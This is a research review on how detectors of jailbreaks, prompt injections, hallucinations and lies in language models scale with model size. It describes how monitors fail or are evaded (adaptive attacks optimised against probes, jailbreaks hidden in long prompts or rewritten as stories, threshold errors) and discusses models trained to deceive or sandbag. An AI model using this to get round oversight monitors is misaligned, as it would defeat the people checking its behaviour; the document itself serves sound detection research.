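These models are all about the same size, yet HiddenDetect's score varies by 0.34 and GradSafe's by 0.16. If Vicuna had 70 billion parameters, it would be easy to credit HiddenDetect's 0.930 to scale. A table like this can show whether a detector works on more than one family, and MTK and the linear probe do. It can't show a trend with size unless the effect is much larger than the differences between families. (Part of the variation may come from the detectors, since Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt GradSafe and HiddenDetect to some of the models.)

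At a 1% FPR, the best result for any internal detector was the linear probe's 42% of attacks on Llama-3.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how particular examples in MTK's bank affect detection by replacing 200 of the 800 harmful ones with prompts built like the suffix attack. At a 5% FPR, detection of that attack on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven types fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the suffix attack from 44% to 32%, and of the others from 47% to below 10%. Replacing the examples with more ordinary harmful requests had a much smaller effect.

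Even the random seed, which determines the examples drawn, made a difference. Out of roughly 50 seeds, those in MTK's released code gave the highest average AUROC on three of the models and the second highest on the fourth. A team that has tuned its examples on the current model should expect some drop in performance on the next one, whatever that model's size.

All the attacks in these tests were already published and were written without knowledge of the detector. Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who could see the detector and optimise against it. HiddenDetect then caught almost none of the attacks on Llama-2 or Vicuna, while MTK still caught 85% of those on Vicuna. Dong and colleagues' probes kept AUROCs above 0.95 against two adaptive attacks, but one of these searched for injections that would hijack the agent, and the other added a sentence telling the model not to represent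 the injection. Neither used the probe's score to search for inputs that would evade it, so both were much weaker tests than Zhang and colleagues'.

### Making the detector larger

Evidence on the size of the detector is easier to find than evidence on the size of the subject model. *PromptArmor* (2025) tested how well three sizes of Qwen3 found injections in an agent's inputs. The 0.6-billion-parameter model was close to useless, and with reasoning switched on it missed 76% of attacks. The 32-billion-parameter model was nearly perfect with or without reasoning. The MOOD results for guard models also concern the size of the detector.

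### Probes on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues give the most detailed account of jailbreak detection on a frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their main difficulty was input length. They trained most of the probes on cyberattack requests of under 10,000 tokens, but users can submit up to about a million tokens, and a harmful request may appear alongside several repositories of ordinary code.

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still averages over the whole prompt, so it can dilute a harmful request in a long prompt much as a plain average does. The MultiMax probe avoids averaging by taking the highest-scoring token for each of several scoring heads. The rolling attention probe takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Kramár and colleagues also searched for probe designs with AlphaEvolve, in which a language model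 repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at one similar to MultiMax.

The table shows percentages. "Rewritten" attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as part of a story. The last column is the weighted error across all tests, with false alarms on ordinary traffic given the most weight.

| Detector | False alarms, long prompts | Missed, short | Missed, long | Missed, multi-turn | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, rewritten | Weighted error |
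|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.5 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.4 |
| MultiMax | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 5.4 |
| Rolling attention | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.6 |
| AlphaEvolve | 1.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 2.5 |
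| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, prompted | 0.2 | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.2 |

The linear and attention probes worked reasonably well on short attacks but missed nearly all long ones. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. The rolling and AlphaEvolve probes did nearly as well without that training. Taking a maximum over tokens can cause false alarms on long prompts, because any one of a million harmless tokens might score highly. MultiMax raised false alarms on 7.8% of long ordinary prompts.

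The linear probe's results probably understate what such a probe can do, because Kramár and colleagues tuned their training settings for larger probes. On a separate set of tasks with the open model Gemma 2 9B, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while logistic regression, which is also linear, reached about 0.95 in earlier work.

No probe design handled every distribution shift. The rolling probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, missed a quarter of multi-turn attacks, where the harmful aim emerges over several messages. This may be partly because the training set contained 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn ones. The probe also missed 42% of the rewritten requests, and the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

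The study shows that a probe can perform nearly as well as a prompted language model on a frontier system. It doesn't show whether Gemini is easier or harder to probe than a smaller model, because the main tests used activations from only one model. Input length had a far larger effect than most of those reported for model size. A probe that performs well on short prompts could miss almost everything it is meant to detect on a new model just because users send that model longer documents.

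### Attacks change while the detector stays the same

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. For part of the collection, they simulated the spread of new jailbreaks by sampling from a website where users voted on which ones worked. They trained a text classifier on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

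Piet and colleagues kept a jailbreak detector up to date without new human labels. Each week, the detector labelled new prompts and was retrained with those labels treated as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, about as good as having people label every prompt. It worked because popular jailbreaks changed gradually, so the old detector could still recognise most new versions.

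Self-labelling fails when an attack is completely new, because the classifier labels it harmless and is then trained on that wrong label. For these cases, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, attaches the jailbreak to other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether a model now answers them. This detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 0.2% for the retrained classifier, but it found some automatically generated attacks that the classifier missed.

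The dataset contains reusable, single-message jailbreaks written by people who did not know about the classifier, so the classifier's performance could decline faster against determined attackers. The classifier took only text as input, and an activation probe's performance might decline at a different rate.

A decline in detection caused by changing attacks can easily be mistaken for an effect of model size, because larger models are usually released months after smaller ones. A team that tests its old model's detector on last year's attacks and its new model's detector on this year's could see detection get worse even if the new model's activations are just as easy to read. Running both models on both sets of attacks would separate the two effects.

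## Hallucinations and other factual errors

Some studies of factual errors have the model read true and false statements that someone else wrote, and test whether a detector can tell them apart. Others have the model answer questions and test whether a detector can find its mistakes. Detectors do very well on supplied statements and mostly improve with model size. They do much worse on the model's own errors, and how their performance changes with model size depends on the detector.

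### Reading true and false text

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* has the widest comparison on supplied text, covering 25 models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each test case is a question or conversation followed by a factual or hallucinated reply. The cases come from TruthfulQA and two conversation datasets, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The model reads the whole text, and a linear probe classifies the activations at the last token. The table gives the AUROC of the best layer for four families of instruction-tuned models, from smallest to largest.

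| Family | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B) | 0.867, 0.906, 0.940, 0.950, 0.960 | 0.921, 0.942, 0.958, 0.965, 0.971 | 0.911, 0.926, 0.946, 0.958, 0.960 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B) | 0.912, 0.922, 0.949, 0.967, 0.969 | 0.948, 0.952, 0.963, 0.972, 0.968 | 0.942, 0.940, 0.951, 0.958, 0.959 |
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 0.936, 0.941, 0.962 | 0.961, 0.964, 0.967 | 0.951, 0.957, 0.967 |
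| Llama-3.1 (8B, 70B) | 0.953, 0.979 | 0.970, 0.965 | 0.953, 0.969 |

On TruthfulQA, AUROC rises from 0.86–0.91 for models with under two billion parameters to about 0.98 for the largest Llama. The researchers describe the increase as monotonic in every family, which is true on TruthfulQA, but on HaluEval the largest Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models score slightly below the next size down. These differences are all smaller than 0.01, and the scores are so close to the ceiling that the differences are not very informative.

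The trend is clearer in the error, measured as one minus AUROC. In Qwen2.5, it falls by about 21% on TruthfulQA, 10% on HaluEval and 8% on FaithDial each time model size doubles. Wu and Wei's figure for false statements in the same family is 14%, near the middle of that range, although they used different text and a different probe.

The researchers picked each model's best layer after seeing the results, which tends to favour models with more layers. They also chose five layers using the training data and averaged the probes from those layers. No score changed by more than 0.008, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the trend.

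### A shift in the average

The same study looked at what the probe detects in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Let δ be the average activation vector for hallucinated replies minus the average for factual ones. Scoring each reply only by how far its activation vector lies along δ gives an average AUROC of 0.834, while the full probe reaches 0.952.

Most of the gap comes from noise that activations share. Suppose a model has two activations, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Hallucinated replies raise the first activation by one unit on average and leave the second unchanged, so δ = (1, 0). Scoring replies by the first activation alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. But the second activation shows how much of the first is shared noise, and subtracting 0.9 times the second from the first raises AUROC to 0.95. In general, the best direction for normally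 distributed activations is:

w = Σ⁻¹δ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix within each class, as in Mahalanobis distance. With about 4,000 activations, Σ is hard to estimate from a few thousand examples. A method that pulls the noisy estimates towards simpler values reached 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network changed AUROC by at most 0.002 on any model and dataset. A more elaborate probe is therefore of little benefit for classifying supplied text.

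The researchers also removed the mean shift δ from the activations, and the probe's AUROC fell to 0.499. They take this as evidence that detection requires the shift, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing δ gives both classes the same average, which leaves logistic regression nothing to learn, so a logistic regression probe for jailbreaks or any other target would fail in the same way. The AUROC of 0.834 along δ is better evidence that the signal is simple. None of these tests compares model sizes, so they don't show whether the shift grows with scale.

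The shift also points in different directions on different datasets. The cosine similarity of the mean shifts averages 0.12 between datasets, compared with 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories. When the researchers moved a probe on Mistral 7B from one dataset to another, its AUROC averaged only 0.703, even after they adapted it with 500 examples from the new dataset. A probe that scores 0.95 on one dataset may therefore be detecting something specific to that dataset's false replies. Reply length alone has an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61, so it does not explain the probe's score. *PARALLAX* recommends a baseline that uses all the words, which would be a stronger check.

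### From supplied text to the model's own answers

In a small pilot, the researchers had Qwen2.5 7B write its own answers to TruthfulQA, of which 447 were factual and 370 hallucinated. The probe for supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.943, but its mean-shift direction had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers. With 817 answers, that is indistinguishable from guessing. The mean shift for the model's own answers was nearly at right angles to the one for supplied answers.

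The pilot showed that a direction can score highly on supplied text and still fail to detect the model's own mistakes. Goel and colleagues' arithmetic probes showed a similar gap between planted mistakes and the model's own wrong answers. The pilot tested only one direction on one model, and a probe trained on the model's own answers might still have found a signal, so the result doesn't show that the model's errors are undetectable.

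Which detectors work also depends on whether the text was supplied or the model wrote it. On supplied text, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.533, and asking the model whether the reply was true reached 0.660. A false reply written by someone else can be as predictable as a true one, so perplexity is more useful when the model writes the answer itself.

A simplified model shows why the trends with size might differ too. Suppose a language model knows the answers to a fraction k of all questions. On those, it recognises supplied answers perfectly as true or false, and on the rest it has no idea. A detector then ranks a random false answer above a random true one if the model knows the answer to either question, and otherwise has to guess. This gives:

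AUROC = 1 − (1 − k)²/2

If the model has learned half the answers, its AUROC on supplied text is 0.875, and this rises to 0.995 if it has learned 90%. The model's own answers, however, are right whenever it has learned the answer and usually wrong when it hasn't, so the detector has to distinguish learned answers from guesses. Learning more facts makes errors rarer but doesn't make the remaining ones easier to detect. They become easier to detect only if the larger model is better at identifying its own guesses.

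### Do larger models sense when they are wrong?

The best early evidence that larger models are better at recognising their own errors comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. In one of its two tests, a model answered a question, then saw its answer again and judged whether it was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones better in larger models on almost all tasks. The separation improved further when the model also saw several of its other attempts at the same question.

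The second method predicts, before the model answers, whether the answer will be right. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, then added an output to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the share that were correct. The 52-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without further training, it reached 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. Scores on these unfamiliar tasks generally rose with model size.

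A model could predict its own results well just by recognising hard questions. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, so the predictions depend at least partly on the model's own knowledge.

They also had models judge answers by models of other sizes, and found that smaller models' answers were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the size of the judge. This separates two effects of scale that self-evaluation tests combine, since a larger model is better at judging answers but also gives answers that are harder to judge. In most of the self-evaluation tests, the improvement in judging was the larger effect. It is uncertain how much harder larger models' answers are to judge, because some scores in the study depend on how often the model is right.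 On coding tasks, for example, small models look well calibrated mainly because nearly all their answers are wrong.

### Probes against output confidence

*Detection Without Correction* compares a linear probe with the model's output confidence on 500 questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The models write their own answers, and the confidence score is based on the probabilities of the chosen tokens, adjusted for length. The last two columns give AUROC.

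| Model | Questions answered correctly | Probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia 410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence is ahead on all five models with at least 410 million parameters. Its lead is largest on Pythia 6.9B, at 0.101, and is 0.081 on Qwen2.5 7B. (The paper's text gives 0.157 and 0.087, which don't match its table.)

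Within Pythia, confidence detects errors better with each increase in size, while the probe improves up to 1.4 billion parameters and then gets worse. Testing only the probe would therefore make errors seem harder to detect in the largest model. However, the probe's drop in AUROC from 0.726 to 0.660 could be partly chance, because with 500 questions each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.05 either way. The probe did best on Pythia 1.4B, where Carmichael's signal had collapsed.

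The probe may also have had too little data. Its training set had only about 400 answers, and Wu and Wei found that probes can need thousands of labels to approach their best performance. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on 8,000 examples per dataset. On Qwen2.5 7B's answers to TriviaQA, a small neural network that reads one layer's activations had an AUROC of 0.823, compared with 0.697 for perplexity. *Detection Without Correction* found the opposite order for the same model and dataset. The two papers also used different types of probe, but the number of labels is the most likely explanation. A team with a few hundred labelled errors should probably start with output confidence, and one with several thousand should try both output confidence and a probe.

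In *Detection Without Correction*, the probe's AUROC before the model had written anything was 0.663 on Pythia 1.4B but 0.603 on Pythia 6.9B and 0.630 on Qwen2.5 7B. These are far below the 0.864 of the 52-billion-parameter model, which was fine-tuned on a much larger training set with all its weights free to change. *Detection Without Correction* also tried to correct errors by adding the probe's direction to the activations at six strengths, but this didn't correct a single wrong answer in any of its seven models.

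### Other signals in the model's own answers

Zhang and colleagues propose a detector, the ICR Probe, that measures how each layer changes the activations. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network adds information stored in the model's weights. The ICR score compares the direction of a token's update with the tokens that attention focused on. If the two match, attention probably drove the update; otherwise, the feed-forward network probably did. The probe averages the scores over all tokens to get one number per layer, and a small neural network uses those numbers to classify the answer.

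The table compares this detector with the neural network that reads activations directly, on three sizes of Qwen2.5. It leaves out HaluEval because it is unclear whether the models wrote its answers themselves.

| Dataset | ICR Probe: 3B, 7B, 14B | Network on activations: 3B, 7B, 14B |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.778, 0.746, 0.763 | 0.692, 0.693, 0.698 |
| HotpotQA | 0.791, 0.792, 0.775 | 0.775, 0.775, 0.721 |
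| TriviaQA | 0.763, 0.768, 0.785 | 0.752, 0.823, 0.776 |

Neither detector shows a consistent trend with model size. Zhang and colleagues call their signal "largely scale-invariant", but they tested only three sizes spanning less than a factor of five, which is a weak test of that claim. The signal seems to depend on the model writing the answer itself. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports an average AUROC of 0.578 for the ICR Probe on supplied text, but cautions that the probe was not designed for this setting.

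Methods that need no labels make comparisons across sizes simpler, because they avoid the question of how much training data each probe gets. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two such methods from image classification. They treat the choice of the next token as classification, with one class for each token in the vocabulary. The model's final layer gives each token c a raw score, w_c · h + b_c, and the token with the highest score is its preferred choice. Their better method measures how far the activations h would have to move before another token tied with the preferred one:

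distance to c = |(w_top − w_c) · h + b_top − b_c| / ‖w_top − w_c‖

The distance the activations have to move is the gap between the two raw scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. If the gap is 2 and that length is 4, the distance is 0.5. The method then divides this distance by the length of h (for models like those tested, which have no b terms) and averages the result over the alternative tokens and all steps of the answer. A short average distance suggests that the model was close to writing something else.

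Liu and colleagues tested this on CommonsenseQA, where models reason in writing before choosing one of five options. The table gives AUROC for Qwen3.

| Score | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary distance | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.639 | 0.669 | 0.657 |
| Perplexity | 0.546 | 0.578 | 0.573 | 0.587 | 0.584 |

Boundary distance improves by 0.08 between the smallest model and the 8-billion-parameter one, about twice as much as perplexity does. It drops slightly by 32 billion parameters, but with about 1,200 questions that drop is within the noise, so the trend is best read as a rise followed by a plateau. Liu and colleagues say that boundary distance's advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers are only a few tokens long.

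Even the best of these scores are low compared with those on supplied text. On Llama 3.2 3B's own answers to TruthfulQA, the better method for that dataset had an AUROC of 0.682, while the linear probe for supplied TruthfulQA answers had an AUROC of 0.931 on the same model. Part of the gap is because the probe was trained on labelled data, but the pilot on Qwen2.5 suggests that the source of the answers also matters.

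### Models trained on a knowledge graph

When an ordinary language model gives a wrong answer, it is hard to know whether the fact was missing from the training data, was there but not learned, or was stated falsely. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, a 2024 study from Google DeepMind, removes this uncertainty by training models from scratch on a database of facts. Each fact has a subject, a predicate and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and the date. The researchers give a model the subject and predicate, and count its answer as a hallucination if it matches no object listed for that pair in the training data.

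Researchers trained models with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on about 6.5 million facts, and others on ten times as many. For a fixed set of facts, larger models and models trained for longer hallucinated less. Each fact appeared only once per pass through the data, so the models needed more than 20 passes to learn the facts well. Even then, the largest model hallucinated on about 5% of the facts in the smaller training set. Always choosing the most likely token cut this to 1.5%. On facts outside the training set, every model was wrong at least half the time. Adding more facts raised the hallucination rate at any model size, because the model had more to memorise.

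The researchers then trained detectors on five answers from each model to every question. They varied two features of the detector:

- **When it judges.** A sentence detector reads the complete fact and then decides whether the object is hallucinated. A token detector tries to flag the first wrong token.
- **What it can change.** A "head" detector adds an output layer to a frozen copy of the subject model, much like a linear probe. A "full" detector retrains all the weights of the copy. Because it doesn't have to preserve the model's other abilities, it gives a rough upper limit on what a team could achieve by training the model to critique itself or to say "I don't know".

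Full detectors performed better than head detectors. Token detectors usually had higher accuracy than sentence detectors but lower AUC-PR. Head detectors that read individual tokens often performed best in the later layers, but not in the last one.

Detector accuracy tended to rise with the size of the subject model, partly because accuracy tends to rise automatically as errors become rarer. But AUC-PR fell as models grew, and the precision-recall curves for the largest models were generally the lowest. The researchers concluded that larger models' hallucinations are harder to detect.

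The study doesn't show that this fall would remain after adjusting for the change in base rate. The researchers wrongly state in a caption that AUC-PR does not depend on the share of hallucinations. They acknowledge among the limitations that the changing hallucination rate strongly affected the detectors, and that they adjusted for it only by using AUC-PR and the precision-recall curves.

A lower hallucination rate could account for a very large fall in AUC-PR. A detector with normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.95 has an AUC-PR of about 0.95 if half of all answers are hallucinated, but about 0.66 if only 5% are. The researchers could find out whether this explains the fall by using each model's hallucination rate to convert their precision-recall curves into false positive rates.

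Even a fall in AUROC might only mean that the detector had fewer examples to learn from, since a model that hallucinates a tenth as often produces a tenth as many hallucinations for training. But each detector starts as a copy of its subject model, so the largest models also had the largest detectors. If their errors were still harder to detect with equal numbers of examples, that would be strong evidence for the researchers' conclusion.

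The setting also limits how far the result applies. The facts were presented in a fixed format with no rewording or repetition, and the detectors were trained only on questions whose answers had appeared in the training data. Common facts appear many times in an ordinary model's training data, and many of the model's errors concern facts that appear there rarely or never.

### A larger reader

A company can also check answers with a separate model, which is the only option if it uses a closed model through an API. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) gave a source document, a question and a finished answer to a small open model, the reader, and classified the answer from the reader's internal activity. The most useful signal was how much each of the reader's attention heads focused on the source. Low attention to the source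 while reading an answer suggests that the source doesn't support the answer.

On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that six language models wrote from source documents, seven readers with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters had similar AUROCs, from 0.814 to 0.837. Within families, the larger reader's AUROC was 0.010 higher in Qwen2.5 and 0.023 higher in Gemma 2, but 0.005 lower in Llama 3. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen beat four larger readers from other families.

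The true effect of reader size may be somewhat larger, because all seven detectors also received a score from the same external hallucination detector, which would tend to make their results more alike. On a different benchmark, with longer source documents, the spread in AUROC was 3.5 points.

RAGTruth includes answers from three sizes of Llama-2, so the study also provides a small test in which the subject model grows while the reader stays fixed. The table gives AUROC.

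| Reader | Llama-2 7B answers | Llama-2 13B answers | Llama-2 70B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.840 | 0.843 | 0.828 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.821 |

Both readers found the largest model's hallucinations slightly harder to detect, but the test set has only about 380 answers per model, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. Both readers also scored 0.849 on GPT-4's answers, their best result for any of the six models. Hallucinations from stronger models are therefore not always harder to detect, at least when the detector has the source document.

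### How the results fit together

Whether the detector has to know the facts explains much of the pattern. A probe for supplied text relies on the subject model's own knowledge, which grows with the model's size. On RAGTruth, the source document contains the facts, so a small reader model does almost as well as a larger one. Singh and colleagues found a bigger gap on MedHallu, a medical dataset, where AUROC ranged from 0.952 for the 1.4-billion-parameter reader to 0.990 for Qwen2.5 7B. They attribute this gap to the larger models' biomedical knowledge.

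Knowledge can't help a model detect its own errors in the same way, because the model usually makes them when it lacks the relevant knowledge. However, its estimates of its own uncertainty can improve. The rise in output confidence across Pythia and the results on self-evaluation suggest that they do, while the plateau in Qwen3 and the flat results for the ICR Probe suggest that the gains are neither steady nor guaranteed. As models grow, they also stop making easy errors before hard ones. If a small model gets both obscure dates and capital cities wrong, and a larger one gets only the dates wrong, the larger model may be better at detecting its mistakes and still get the same AUROC.

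None of these studies clearly shows that detection of a model's own errors gets worse with size. The knowledge-graph study makes the strongest claim that it does, but its measure falls as errors become rarer. Smaller models' answers are easier to judge at every judge size, which is better evidence that the errors that remain in larger models are harder to detect, though a better detector could make up for this.

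An experiment could separate these effects by having models of every size in one family answer the same questions, then training a probe on each model to judge every model's answers. The number of labelled errors would have to be the same throughout. If probes on larger models did better on the same answers, model size would be improving the probes' ability to detect errors. If every probe did worse on the larger models' answers, those models' errors would be harder to detect. A probe's advantage on its own model's answers would show how much it gains from reading that model's uncertainty.

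A team that can't run the full grid can still collect a few hundred wrong answers from the new model and test the detector on them, using output confidence as a baseline. A high AUROC on a ready-made set of true and false statements doesn't replace this test, even if that AUROC has risen with every previous model.

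## Deception, prompted and trained in

A model that lies has the relevant fact but states something else, unlike a model that hallucinates, which usually lacks the fact. The fact may still show in the lying model's activations, which makes lies a promising target for probes. In most experiments, lies are easier to detect in larger or more capable models, but nearly all of those experiments instructed the model to lie or gave it lies to read. Safety researchers worry more about lies that a model learns to tell in training, without being instructed to, and there is much less evidence on those.

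### Showing that a model believes otherwise

Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They do not require an intent to deceive, which everyday usage usually includes, but they do require the model to hold the belief in the context where it makes the statement, so that a detector has something to find. *Telling FIBS*, a study from FAR.AI, uses almost the same definition but does not require the statement to be false in fact. Under both definitions, a misleading but true answer is not a lie.

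Nobody can observe a belief directly, so *Telling FIBS* accepts any of the following as evidence of one:

- The conversation establishes the fact, for example through a search result that the model has just read.
- The model gives the true answer to a neutral question and a false one under pressure.
- The model did well in training that required it to learn the fact.

Without evidence that a model believes the opposite of what it says, nobody can tell whether a detector that scores at chance missed the lies or had none to find. Cooney and colleagues also point out that gathering this evidence is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies that some method can already expose. Detectors may do worse on lies that no method can expose.

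Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Several of the teams that trained the models had checked only that they behaved as intended. One of these teams wrote that its models, which were trained to underperform on tests, "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

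Many of these families start from Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even before it is trained to deceive. It wrongly answered yes to 4 of 22 questions about its goals and training, including whether it had a hidden objective. When asked about four specific secrets it didn't have, it confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, while two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models confessed at most 2.5% of the time. A confession or denial from Llama 3.3 is therefore poor evidence of what it believes.

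### The Apollo probe and its threshold

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known activation probe for lies in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They wanted to catch models whose output looks harmless but whose internal reasoning is not. They trained probes on two simple datasets, then tested them in more realistic settings. One dataset contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive, and the other contains answers to short role-playing scenarios.

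Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe that uses contrasting instructions, which they call the Apollo probe after the organisation behind it. It works as follows:

1. Put short factual statements after a system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) that asks for either honesty or deception.
2. Cut off the last five words of each statement and record the activations at one layer for the last five tokens that remain.
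3. Fit a classifier that separates the honest condition from the deceptive one.
4. Score a new answer by averaging the classifier's output over all its tokens, leaving out any written reasoning.
5. Set the threshold so that it flags 1% of answers to ordinary, harmless instructions.

The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all the harmless answers, although the probe's score for an answer is the average of its token scores.

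This can go wrong when answers differ in length. Suppose 97 harmless answers have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and three more have five tokens each, all scoring 2. A threshold of 1 flags only 15 of the 9,715 tokens, or about 0.15%, but it flags three of the 100 answers, because averaging the scores within each answer makes a short answer count as much as a long one.

The share of deceptive answers caught in the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2% when the threshold was set on whole answers. Since only the threshold changed, the old one must have been too lenient, with a real false positive rate above 1%. The correction leaves the probe's AUROC unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable, and that a small change such as reading a different layer could greatly change the share caught. Comparing model sizes requires choosing a new layer and threshold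 for every model, so this instability can easily be mistaken for a trend with size.

The probe also made mistakes its developers couldn't explain. Apollo Research describes one case in which the probe flagged an honest answer. The organisation was especially interested in harder tests, where the deception isn't obvious from the transcript.

### Larger models and lies on request

Two studies found that linear probes detect deception more accurately in larger models. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo et al., 2025) found that probes performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion.

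In *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, Nordby and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models across a much wider range of sizes, from 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in size, or roughly 13% over the whole range. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.81, so a straight line accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy between models.

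The probe's design mattered more than model size on some tests. The best layer varied between models and tasks, and single-layer probes failed completely on some types of deception. Combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 29% on a test about insider trading and by 78% on one about hiding dangerous knowledge. The 78% has to be a relative gain, for example from 0.50 to 0.89. At 5% per tenfold increase in size, even a model a thousand times larger would gain less than 29%.

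### A training pipeline with a lie detector inside

The most easily misread trend comes from another FAR.AI study, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. Undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion, with the detector set to catch 99% of lies. It would be natural to conclude that the detector misses fewer lies in larger models. But the figures describe models at the end of a long training process, in which the detector has only one part:

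1. Each training example gives the model some background information, a user's question, and two prewritten answers, one truthful and one deceptive. In one example, the assistant knows that an activist's personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. A deceptive answer tells her only that the protest is going well.
2. The researchers train a linear probe on the original model's middle layer to recognise deceptive answers, and set its threshold to catch a chosen share of them, from 60% to 99%.
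3. A simulated labeller then picks the better answer in each pair. If the probe has missed the lie, the labeller is a cheap one who prefers the lie 73% of the time. If the probe has flagged it, an expensive labeller takes over and picks the lie only 12% of the time.
4. The model trains on the preferred answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the labellers' preferences, and the first model then practises producing answers that the reward model scores highly.
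5. GPT-4o judges whether the trained model's answers are deceptive, and the researchers count the deceptive ones that the probe doesn't flag.

The result is p·(1 − TPR), the share of all answers that are deceptive and go unflagged, so it also falls if the model tells fewer lies. The probe's AUROC on the prewritten answers was already above 0.98 at every size, which left little room for improvement. Larger models told fewer undetected lies even before the final stage of training, and Hollinsworth and colleagues think this helps to explain the fall. This tendency outweighed an opposing effect, which was that larger reward models learned the cheap labeller's preference for lies better when the threshold was lenient.

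The 99% setting applies to prewritten lies during labelling, while the final count always uses one fixed setting, which the study gives as 99.9%. Even if every answer from the smallest model had been a lie, the probe would have missed a third of them. The lies a model tells after this training are evidently much harder for the probe to catch than the ones in the dataset.

In this pipeline, the fall in undetected deception held for thresholds that caught at least 80% of lies, even without the 405-billion-parameter model, which had few runs. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar but noisier trend. However, every lie in the dataset contradicts something in the conversation, so Hollinsworth and colleagues expect a monitor that reads the text to do better than a probe here.

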